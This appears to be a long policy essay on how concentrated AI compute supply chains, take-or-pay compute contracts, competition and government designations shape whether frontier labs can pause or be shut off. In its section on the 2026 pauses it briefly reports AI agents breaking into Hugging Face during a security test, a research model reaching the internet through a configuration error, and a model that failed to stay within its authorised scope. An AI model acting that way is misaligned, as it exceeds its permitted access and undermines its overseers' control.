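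The minerals are not comparable with the rest of the table because Akimitsu counts countries there instead of companies, and several Chinese companies could compete with one another inside China's 99%. His index for frontier models was around 490 in 2025 when he counted the companies releasing them, but about 5,539 in 2026, on incomplete data, when he counted the companies' home countries, because nearly all of the companies are American or Chinese. Part of the rise towards raw materials therefore comes from the switch from companies to countries. But he counts companies at every stage from cloud to lithography, and the index still rises from 1,410 to the maximum across those stages.

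A high index also doesn't mean that a supplier can make AI much more expensive. Akimitsu shows that a 1% rise in an ingredient's price raises the product's cost by 1% times the ingredient's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, tripling its price would make the chip about 0.2% more expensive. The danger he sees is a shortage, because if the gallium ran out, nobody could make the chip at any price.

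TSMC's hold on packaging is another reason a lab that buys from several clouds can still run short of chips. TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the lithography machines, have the most concentrated positions in the supply chain. But they have less reason than Google or Amazon to care what a lab releases, because they don't sell computing to Anthropic, run marketplaces for its models or compete with it.

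### How often the leader changes

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score for each AI model. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the top place on the index changed hands 17 times, and the median leader kept it for about seven weeks. Such frequent changes are evidence against the idea that whoever is ahead will stay ahead. They also weaken the suppliers' position, since a supplier that backs the current leader may not have a stake in the next one.

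The lead passed among a few established labs. Close competition between them doesn't show that a new lab could catch up. Customers and investors benefit from this competition, but only a handful of companies still decide when to release the most dangerous models. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, so it could miss a lead that a lab keeps private.

The best example of a fifth competitor is xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. By the end of 2025 it was using about 615,000 H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI had a year earlier. So a new company could reach the frontier's scale in under three years, at least with one of the world's richest people behind it. It is less encouraging for competition that xAI's owner, SpaceX, now rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic and also rents capacity to Google, two of the labs xAI set out to beat. However, Epoch also reports that xAI is expanding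 Colossus 2.

Chinese companies provide stronger evidence that the frontier is open. They owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta. Yet they released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's 2025 sample, against 68 from American organisations. The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, both of which may be substantial, and the release count doesn't measure quality. Even so, if compute alone decided who could take part, Chinese companies probably couldn't have released so many competitive models with so little hardware.

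### Whether more suppliers and investors mean more competition

By the spring of 2026, OpenAI was buying compute from Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon as well as Microsoft, and Anthropic had added CoreWeave and SpaceX to its existing suppliers, Google and Amazon. The labs also use a wider range of chips.

But Google, Amazon and CoreWeave supply both labs, so although each lab has gained suppliers, the industry as a whole has gained few. Marciniak makes a similar point about customers, who may choose between several models that all depend on the same cloud or chip company. Even Meta, an integrated lab, rents computing from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave on top of what it owns. If Google raised its prices or ran short of capacity, it would affect three of the five frontier labs as customers and DeepMind as part of Google.

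Overlapping suppliers can still compete. Google can't charge Anthropic whatever it likes if Amazon wants the same business and has spare machines, but the rise in rental prices suggests that few suppliers had spare machines in 2026.

CoreWeave is also evidence that new companies can enter the cloud business. It had almost no cloud revenue at the end of 2023, but by the end of 2025 it was bringing in more than $1.5 billion a quarter and had become one of the ten largest providers, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. In 2025, AI Now had dismissed it as a heavily indebted company that depended almost entirely on Microsoft and other giants it was supposed to compete with. That criticism is still partly right. CoreWeave relies less on Microsoft now that its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but they are still the same few large buyers,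 and Nvidia is one of its investors.

Cloud market share shifts among the largest providers. Amazon's share fell by two percentage points in the year to the second quarter of 2026 while Google's rose by two, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Nvidia's sales may be becoming less concentrated. Its five biggest customers accounted for slightly more than half of its data centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026, but other customers' purchases grew faster, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. If that continues, the five largest owners' share of the world's compute could stop rising. But one quarter is weak evidence, given that their share rose by eight percentage points over two years.

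Anthropic and SpaceX can now sell shares to the public. This helps a lab bargain with its suppliers, but it doesn't obviously help anyone start a new one. Public investors have given most of their money to companies that already lead, and those companies spend it on compute that a newcomer would have to match. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest data centre owners will invest $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

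Newcomers also have access to less compute than the totals suggest. Epoch estimates that the five best-equipped frontier labs used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A new lab could in principle rent some of the rest, but much of it is already used for other work, such as choosing the posts and advertisements that people see on Instagram, and much of it belongs to Google and Meta, which have frontier labs of their own.

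### Open-weight models and falling prices

An open-weight model's trained parameters can be downloaded, run and modified by anyone. If such models are nearly as good as the best closed ones, a company that loses access to Claude or ChatGPT can switch to one, and a new lab can build on one instead of training its own from scratch. *The Epoch Brief* reports that since January 2026 open models have trailed the closed frontier by about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The average gap was 8 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

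Akimitsu reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, although the same doubts about OpenRouter's customers apply. These models' success also puts pressure on other labs' prices. Marciniak (2026) accepts in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that open models, rented computing and the falling cost of running a model make it easier to enter the market.

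Running a large open model still takes a lot of compute, however, and the big clouds all offer open-weight models to their customers. A hospital that replaces Claude with a free Chinese model may stop depending on the lab but keep paying Amazon, which is close to what AI Now predicted. The hospital does gain some freedom, because it can move an open model to any cloud with suitable chips or buy its own machines to run it, while a closed model runs only where its maker allows.

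Competition from open models also depends on companies continuing to publish them. Giving away a model makes sense for a company that is behind and wants to take customers from the leaders. If it caught up, it would have more reason to start charging. Governments might stop it from publishing a model that could help someone make a weapon. Models already published would remain available, but they would fall further behind the leading models each month.

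A four-month lag will hardly matter to a hospital summarising patient notes, but it matters more when progress is faster. If closed models began to improve twice as fast while the lag stayed at four months, the 8-point gap would grow to roughly 16 points. And if AI systems took over much of AI research, a leading lab might use its better models to widen its lead. The comparison also covers only released models, so if a lab uses its best model internally for three months before releasing it, the real lag behind that lab is closer to seven months.

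### Where a newcomer could still compete

New companies can enter most easily just behind the frontier, where a team can start from an open-weight model, rent compute temporarily and sell a useful product within months. Entering the frontier itself takes tens of billions of dollars, so the realistic challengers are companies such as Meta that already have the money, or Chinese labs that can do more with less compute. The labs already at the frontier can clearly challenge one another for the lead.

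Newcomers to cloud computing can grow quickly but have trouble reaching the size of Google or Microsoft, and electricity is becoming the main obstacle. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, according to Akimitsu, and new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build. A company that secured its electricity early therefore has an advantage that a richer latecomer can't simply buy.

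Nvidia faces more competition in chip design than its 65.5% share suggests, but much of it comes from cloud owners. About four fifths of Google's compute already runs on chips of its own design. If Google takes more sales from Nvidia, the concentration index for chip design will fall and the market will look more competitive. Yet Google already owns a quarter of the world's AI compute, runs a frontier lab and holds a large stake in another. Because the index is calculated separately for each stage, it doesn't measure how much stronger a company becomes by gaining ground at several stages at once.

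Advanced packaging and lithography are closed to newcomers for now. Only one company makes the lithography machines, so a lab can't get around this by switching suppliers. Akimitsu thinks governments could build rival capacity in mineral refining, where production is far more concentrated than the deposits are. That would take years, and it would help with minerals sooner than with the machines.

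The premise that only a few companies will remain at the frontier is mostly right, even though none has kept the lead for long. About five companies have enough compute to compete at the frontier, and two of them rent most of their compute, chiefly from a few large cloud providers.

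## Whether spending commitments make it harder to stop

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two frontier labs that rent most of their compute, have committed years in advance to pay for much of it. Both have published policies on when a model would be too dangerous to develop or release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI testing organisation METR, lists commitments to halt development among the features that such policies share. A lab's willingness to halt is probably its most important internal check, because its staff are usually the first to learn that a model is dangerous.

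The bills could make this check too expensive to use. Alder, the invented lab, earns $12.5 million a quarter from its model and owes Birch $5 million a quarter for computing. Suppose it takes the model off sale for three months. If it paid Birch only for the computing it used, it would lose $12.5 million in sales but save $5 million. Under a take-or-pay commitment it would save nothing, so stopping would cost $5 million more. With $10 million in the bank and no other costs, Alder would run out of money after two quarters without sales, whereas with a flexible contract it could keep the model off sale indefinitely.

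*Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes the same mismatch. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage, many of whom can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its spending commitments.

### Anthropic's monthly bill

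The table spreads Anthropic's largest commitments to five suppliers evenly over the life of each contract to give a rough idea of the size of the problem. It uses the latest amounts and the contract periods in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

| Supplier | Commitment | Kind of figure | Cost per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $110 billion over 120 months | Minimum | $0.9 billion |
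| Google | $121.3 billion over 88 months | Minimum | $1.4 billion |
| Microsoft | $47.2 billion over 79 months | Minimum | $0.6 billion |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion over 60 months | Rent, before interest | $2.7 billion |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Ceiling | $3.1 billion at full delivery |
| Total | | | $8.7 billion |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or about $5.7 billion a month. That would barely cover the first four suppliers' combined $5.6 billion and would fall $3 billion short of the whole monthly bill. Tom's Hardware calculated the total bill from slightly older figures and got $103 billion a year.

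Anthropic owes the three minimums and the Broadcom rent in this total unless a supplier breaches its contract or one side defaults, but the SpaceX figure is a maximum. Leaving SpaceX when the contracts allow it would cut the total by more than a third.

Spreading the cost evenly also makes the bill look too high for the first year and too low for the next three, because suppliers mostly charge as they deliver capacity, and much of Broadcom's equipment won't arrive until 2027. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or $3.3 billion a month, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Under all its contracts, including smaller ones not in the table, it owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, or $5.9 billion a month. It then owes about $381 billion over the following 39 months, or $9.8 billion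 a month.

Anthropic has about $237 billion, before fees, that it could put toward its spending commitments. That total combines the $131.8 billion it already held, $26 billion from the private sale, and the $79.4 billion that Hindustan Times reports it raised in its stock market listing.

### A pause in training

If Anthropic stopped training new models for a month but kept selling its existing ones, its compute bill and revenue would stay the same, so at first the pause would cost it no cash.

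Pausing would waste computing that Anthropic has paid for. Training, research and internal use took at least 66% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That share is about $2.2 billion a month at the third quarter's level of spending, and would be $5.8 billion at the $8.7 billion bill. Under a flexible contract, Anthropic could have saved this money by pausing, so the commitments remove a financial reward for caution even though they don't add a new cost.

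However, chips that aren't training a model can serve customers. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and according to its filing, "customer demand exceeds available compute". In the third quarter, it spent about $1.7 billion a month on short-term compute to cover that shortage. A full pause in training and research would have freed compute that cost Anthropic even more. It could then have sold more to customers or let some short-term deals expire, so a brief pause might even have improved its finances.

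Moving chips from training to serving customers works only while customers want more than Anthropic can supply. By 2028 Anthropic will have far more capacity, and if demand falls short, there will be no customers to use the chips taken off training.

The larger cost of a training pause is the delay to the next model. Anthropic's average monthly revenue rose by about $1.8 billion between the second and third quarters, or $0.6 billion per month. If revenue kept rising at that rate, and a one-month pause delayed all of the growth by a month, Anthropic would earn $0.6 billion less in each later month, or about $7 billion less over a year. This estimate is probably too high, because revenue also grows when new customers adopt existing models. But it suggests that Anthropic would lose more from delayed growth than from a month of idle chips.

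The commitments make that growth path harder to leave. Michael Burry, an investor who is sceptical of AI companies, estimates that Anthropic's revenue must grow by at least 11.6% a month through 2027 to meet its commitments, according to Asianet Newsable's *How Will Anthropic Fund Its Massive $900B Spending Commitment*. If he is right and the company has 15 months, three months without growth would mean revenue had to grow by about 14.7% a month in the other twelve, faster than the roughly 13.6% a month it grew in the third quarter.

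### Taking the models off sale

Suppose Anthropic discovers that its main models are dangerous in their current form and withdraws all of them. It would lose $5.7 billion of revenue a month, and part of that loss would occur even without take-or-pay contracts. Serving customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of the year, which would be $2.3 billion of the $8.7 billion monthly bill. Even if Anthropic could stop paying for that compute at will, the withdrawal would still cost it at least $3.4 billion a month.

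Anthropic could clearly survive a three-month withdrawal, which would cost it $17 billion in sales, about 7% of its cash after the listing. In the third quarter, it spent about $1.5 billion a month on things other than compute, such as salaries and cloud marketplace fees, excluding share awards and donations. Adding the $8.7 billion a month for compute gives $10.2 billion, and at that rate its $237 billion would last about 23 months. Under the actual payment schedule, which starts lower and then rises, the money would last about 25 months. Without the proceeds of the listing and the private sale, it would have lasted 13 months if compute payments were spread evenly.

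Anthropic would probably be in trouble well before it ran out of cash. NDTV Profit reports that the company warned investors that slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements. A withdrawal would probably also trigger the harsher terms on Broadcom's convertible notes. If Anthropic had issued the full $42 billion of them, the higher interest would cost it another $1.7 billion a year, and Broadcom could convert the notes into shares worth about $49 billion. Anthropic would then be paying its supplier more because it had acted cautiously, while also needing new lenders.

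Customers might not come back either. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If a fifth of Anthropic's business had moved to a competitor by the end of the withdrawal, the company would keep losing $1.1 billion a month afterward.

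None of the contract exit terms reported by Tom's Hardware allows Anthropic to suspend its payments if it withdraws a model for safety reasons.

A lab has cheaper options than withdrawing a model entirely. It could bring back an older model that it trusts, or sell the dangerous one to fewer people. Anthropic took the second option on 9 November, when it released two variants of the same model. Observer reports that one of them, Claude Mythos 5.2, is available only to vetted organisations. Restricting a model keeps most of the revenue, but it doesn't help if the danger comes from the lab's own use of the model.

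### The pauses of 2026

Both labs stopped some of their work in 2026, after they had already made large spending commitments. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Axios reported that OpenAI halted some training in August. OpenAI did so again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers the second halt. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

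Anthropic mentions its pauses in its prospectus, as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports, and in a post it published in August. In the table, "pre-training" refers to the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. "Reinforcement learning" comes later and rewards the model for succeeding at tasks in simulated environments.

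| Lab | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release; its largest planned training run | Two weeks; the large run waited until 28 August | Sales of released models |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Sales; security tests |
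| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No fixed period | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next flagship model | More than a month | Sales of released models |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments; some security tests before release | Several weeks for the environments | Other training; sales |

These cases refute the strongest version of the argument, that a lab with large bills can't afford to stop at all. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so 11 days of compute cost roughly $1.5 billion. It still halted some of its work, though only part of the $1.5 billion went on that work.

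But all of the training pauses were cheap because sales continued. The longest one with a published length lasted a little over a month. The shelved release is a better test because OpenAI gave up revenue from a finished product, but it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra. Neither lab withdrew the models that bring in most of its revenue.

The labs also had commercial reasons to pause. Anthropic delayed pre-training to protect the new model's parameters from theft, which would have hurt its business as well as public safety. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and a repeat could have led to lawsuits or new laws. A pause would be stronger evidence that the internal check works if the danger fell mainly on people outside the company and few of them knew about it.

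Reports of these pauses mention no objection from an investor or supplier, but that is weak evidence that nobody objected, since such conversations happen in private. Microsoft's 2022 revenue target for OpenAI, for example, became public only because Musk sued. The public evidence suggests that investors tolerated the pauses. Anthropic disclosed its own in its prospectus, and its shares still rose by more than 34% on their first day of trading. Investors also put $11 billion into OpenAI that month, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

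It is harder to say whether OpenAI restarted too early. Before resuming training, it had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research environments, and it fixed the several they found. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found further weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

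### Anthropic's promise to pause

By the time of these pauses, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause training if its safeguards didn't keep up with its models' abilities. The commitment was in the original Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026), but version 3.0 removed it on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

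The company now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals it calls ambitious but nonbinding. According to the essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the company presents some of the stronger safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards would carry on and set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. It did not cite financing. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month, but the timing alone doesn't show that investors asked for the change.

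The timing also makes it less likely that compute contracts led Anthropic to drop its promise to stop in certain conditions. Its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by the end of June 2026, so it signed most of them around or after the time it dropped the promise. Dropping the promise could instead have made Anthropic more willing to sign, since a company that has promised to stop takes a bigger risk when it signs contracts it can't suspend. There is no evidence that Anthropic's managers reasoned this way, but without the promise they had one less reason to ask for flexible terms.

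Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has defended the new policy as preserving the goals of the old one. Mowshowitz disagrees in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the company now promises only to make a good case that a release is safe, and that it judges for itself whether the case is good. A company under financial pressure would find it easier to persuade itself than to break a public promise. But Anthropic did pause after dropping the promise, so the old wording wasn't necessary for pauses of that kind.

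The new policy may soon face a harder test because, according to Rijo, Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. Meeting that definition would trigger further safety requirements.

### Whether money or rivals press harder

Amodei says a richer company can be more patient, and the calculation partly supports him. The listing and the private sale added about ten months to the time Anthropic could survive without revenue. Even before those deals, Anthropic had larger cash reserves than any company outside banking except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026).

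However, Anthropic raised the money to pay for growth. Its commitments through 2030 are nearly twice its cash, so every month of waiting uses money that it will need later. A long pause would also affect its employees. Anthropic has 1.77 billion stock options outstanding, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), and these lose value if the share price falls. OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how much pressure employees can put on a board, whatever their reasons.

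For now, competition still seems to make it harder for a lab to stop than spending commitments do. A lab with Anthropic's contracts but no rivals could withdraw its model for three months and most of its customers would come back, because they would have nowhere else to go. If the lab had no such contracts but faced Anthropic's competitors, it could lose those customers for good, and the competitors would keep improving their models during the pause.

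Anthropic said it changed its policy because of what other developers might do, and it warned investors that pauses could leave it behind competitors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself, and that the company won't slow frontier AI development on its own. If its managers see the competition this way, they would hesitate to pause even without spending commitments.

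The integrated labs are another reason not to overstate the importance of the contracts. Google has already bought the chips that DeepMind uses, and it can't recover that money any more easily than Anthropic can get out of a take-or-pay commitment. But Google can use idle chips in its other businesses, and it has profits from search and advertising to cover its costs while a model is off sale.

Spending commitments and competition also reinforce each other. A lab that loses customers to a competitor still owes its suppliers the same amount, so it has to win new customers quickly, which makes holding back a finished model much harder. Anthropic's bill will be largest from late 2027 onwards. If growth slows before then, its managers could have to decide what to do about a dangerous model when the company has less cash, idle chips, and a supplier entitled to charge it more for falling short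 of its commitments.

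## Whether suppliers and governments can shut a lab off

A lab needs chips to train models and run them for customers. If it won't stop on its own, the companies that supply its compute may be able to force it to, and so may a government that gives those companies orders.

Suppliers and governments can shut a lab off only at a chokepoint, a stage of supply with so few providers that whoever directs them can stop everyone downstream. Akimitsu draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argued in 2019 that a state with authority over such a stage can deny its adversaries access and gather information from whatever passes through.

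### Why compute is easier to control than code

AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern, for four reasons. It is detectable, because a large training run takes thousands of chips in a building that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, meaning that a supplier can withhold chips from a buyer, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm once it is public. It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, only a few firms make the chips and the machines used to manufacture them.

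A cloud provider can measure a training run with a simple multiplication:

operations = chips × peak speed × fraction of peak achieved × seconds

Suppose Alder, the invented lab, rents 20,000 chips from Birch. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Alder gets 40% of that in practice, so the chips together do 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Alder would cross that threshold after 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days. Birch could estimate when this would happen from its own records, without reading Alder's code.

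If Alder instead rented half the chips from Cedar, each provider would record 5 × 10²⁵ operations and neither would see a run above the threshold. To detect the run, someone would have to combine their records, which is easier with three providers than with three hundred.

Controlling compute works best before a lab has finished training a model. Running a single copy takes far fewer chips than training, and a thief who steals the model can run it elsewhere. Sastry and colleagues also warn that some specialised models could be dangerous without much compute, and that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. If that requirement halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take a quarter of that in two years and fall below the threshold.

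How quickly a cut-off works depends on where in the supply chain it happens. A cloud provider can disconnect machines that are already running. Stopping deliveries of new chips would leave a lab with the chips it already had, but a lab that planned to quadruple its compute in a year would end that year with a quarter of what it had planned.

### Cloud providers as enforcers

Governments already use private companies to enforce some rules. Banks have to verify their customers' identities and act against money laundering, and airlines have to verify passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar role for companies that supply compute.

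Under their proposal, Birch would have four roles. As a securer, it would help protect Alder's model from theft. As a record keeper, it would log how much compute Alder used. As a verifier, it would check Alder's identity and whether Alder's reports to the government matched its usage. As an enforcer, it could refuse to run a model that lacked a required licence, or disable one that was copying itself between computers.

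Heim and colleagues think providers could do much of this with information they already have, such as bills and basic data on how customers use the hardware. From those data, a provider can probably tell whether a lab is training a model or serving customers, but it can't tell what the lab trained the model on or whether it ran a particular safety test. To learn those things, Birch would need access to Alder's code, or new technology that let Alder prove such facts without revealing the rest.

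The American version of this idea was narrower. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the scheme to domestic customers, which include OpenAI and Anthropic. In January 2025, President Trump instead revoked the order behind the reporting requirement. A 2021 order still supported the identity checks, but the department had not issued a final rule by mid-2025. Unless it does, the scheme has no legal force, even for foreign customers.

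If a government adopted such a scheme, having few suppliers would make AI safer. Suppose a regulator orders Birch to stop Alder's 145-day run. The run ends if Birch supplies all of Alder's chips, but if Birch supplies only 40% of them, Alder can continue on the rest and finish in about 242 days. The regulator would have to reach every supplier, possibly in several countries, which is why Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential. The dozens of compute contracts that protect Anthropic from an exploitative supplier would also protect it from one with good reason to stop it.

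However, relying on the current providers would create conflicts of interest. Google would be policing its own lab as well as Anthropic, a competitor in which it owns a large stake. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover compute that a company supplies to itself, but self-reporting is a poor substitute for reporting by an outside supplier.

Nobody has tested a full scheme of this kind on a frontier lab. But in 2026, companies and the US government cut off access to AI or compute, or threatened to, under existing contracts and laws.

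### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

SpaceX rents computing to Anthropic while developing a competing model, Grok. It had a practical reason to rent out the data centre, Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of communication delays and mismatched chips.

CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic* reports that in May Elon Musk described the lease as lasting 180 days, after which either side could end it on 90 days' notice. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and that, if compute became very scarce, "we might need it back at some point." He also promised Anthropic a reasonable way out.

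The companies later made the contracts longer. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. Under the June terms, either side could have given notice from about August 2026. The October terms moved that date to early 2027, so SpaceX can't reclaim any machines before about April 2027.

Anthropic would lose a great deal if SpaceX reclaimed the computing capacity it supplies. Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the customer that paid SpaceX about $5.03 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Bloomberg is right, that was about half of the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the quarter. It also almost matches the $5.0 billion Anthropic said it spent on short-term compute, so SpaceX was probably the main source of that compute. Anthropic was therefore more vulnerable that summer than its long list of suppliers suggests.

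SpaceX would lose its largest customer, but it played down that risk in June, when it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could easily rent the capacity to others or use it for its own models. SpaceX had a reason to say this, because it was explaining why it hadn't filed its contracts with that customer, and companies must file contracts on which their business substantially depends. The claim is still plausible while compute is scarce.

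Either side can end the lease without giving a reason, so Musk could end it over safety concerns. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026) reports that he warned the company could create the superintelligence it fears. But he could also end the lease because he wanted the chips for Grok, and Anthropic would have the same 90 days to find replacements. Ending the lease would also take too long to prevent a release planned for next week.

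### OpenAI and Cursor

A lab can also cut off its customers. Cursor is a popular tool that helps programmers write software using models from several labs. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November, 76 days after the notice.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms of service. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* explains that xAI had trained its own models on OpenAI's output, a practice called distillation.

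OpenAI gave safety as one reason for cutting Cursor off. It said it had a new level of responsibility for how customers used Astra, its upcoming model, whose hacking abilities had already led OpenAI to slow development. It refused to give Cursor any future models during the notice period. But stopping a competitor from copying its models would also have been reason enough to cut Cursor off, so the case is weak evidence that labs cut off customers to protect the public.

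Cursor had good alternatives to OpenAI. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quotes Cursor's chief executive as saying that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of its users' traffic. Users could also have reached those models through their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. OpenAI's withdrawal was an opportunity for Anthropic, whose Tom Brown promised more compute for Claude in Cursor.

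OpenAI let the deadline pass without carrying out its threat. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement, described in *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Cursor, now called Grok Build, keeps OpenAI's models and gains access to Astra. In return, OpenAI gets stronger protections over how SpaceX uses the models and their output. If SpaceX honours them, OpenAI gained something useful from the threat without cutting anyone off, although the companies haven't disclosed the financial terms.

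### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about the limits the lab puts on its own model. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account, in which the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and six months later insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

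On 27 February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the Pentagon then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

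The direct financial loss was small, since Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth $200 million, a little over 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The indirect harm is harder to measure, but Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could damage its reputation and make other customers delay or abandon purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

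The ban applies to Amazon, Google and Microsoft only in their work for the Pentagon. They kept doing other business with Anthropic. The cloud marketplaces went on selling Claude, and Anthropic's current minimum commitments to Google and Amazon start in April and May 2026, just after the designation.

A broader order could have done far more damage by making government contractors choose between selling to the Pentagon and selling compute to Anthropic. Three companies, each with government business to protect, could then have cut off much of Anthropic's computing power. A lab that rented from many small providers with no defence work would be much harder to pressure this way.

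### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth relied on two laws. In August, a federal court in California struck down the designation under one of them. That law requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and the court held that a company enforcing its usage limits in good faith is not an adversary. The court also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment.

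In September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate how a product works. The majority counted Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges' view that whether the law applies depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

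The case was still open in mid-November, and the ban remained in place because the September ruling had left it in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Reports differ on whether the dispute is over, partly because the Pentagon's spokesman said that the September ruling completely validated the Pentagon's position.

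An army that relies on a tool needs to know that its maker won't disable it during an operation, and the majority thought Hegseth's fear of this was reasonable. Many people would also rather have an elected government than a private company decide which lawful uses are acceptable. But if the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's limits, it could have let the contract lapse and bought from another lab, without labelling Anthropic a security risk or restricting its contractors.

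The majority's reading of the law matters more for catastrophic risk than the lost contract does. Labs also train models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, and under this reading that training could count as manipulation too. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding the lab was necessary for national security, and it has no obvious reason to object to those refusals. But a lab that wants government work now has a reason to hesitate before building in a limit that officials might dislike. Anthropic argues that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor.

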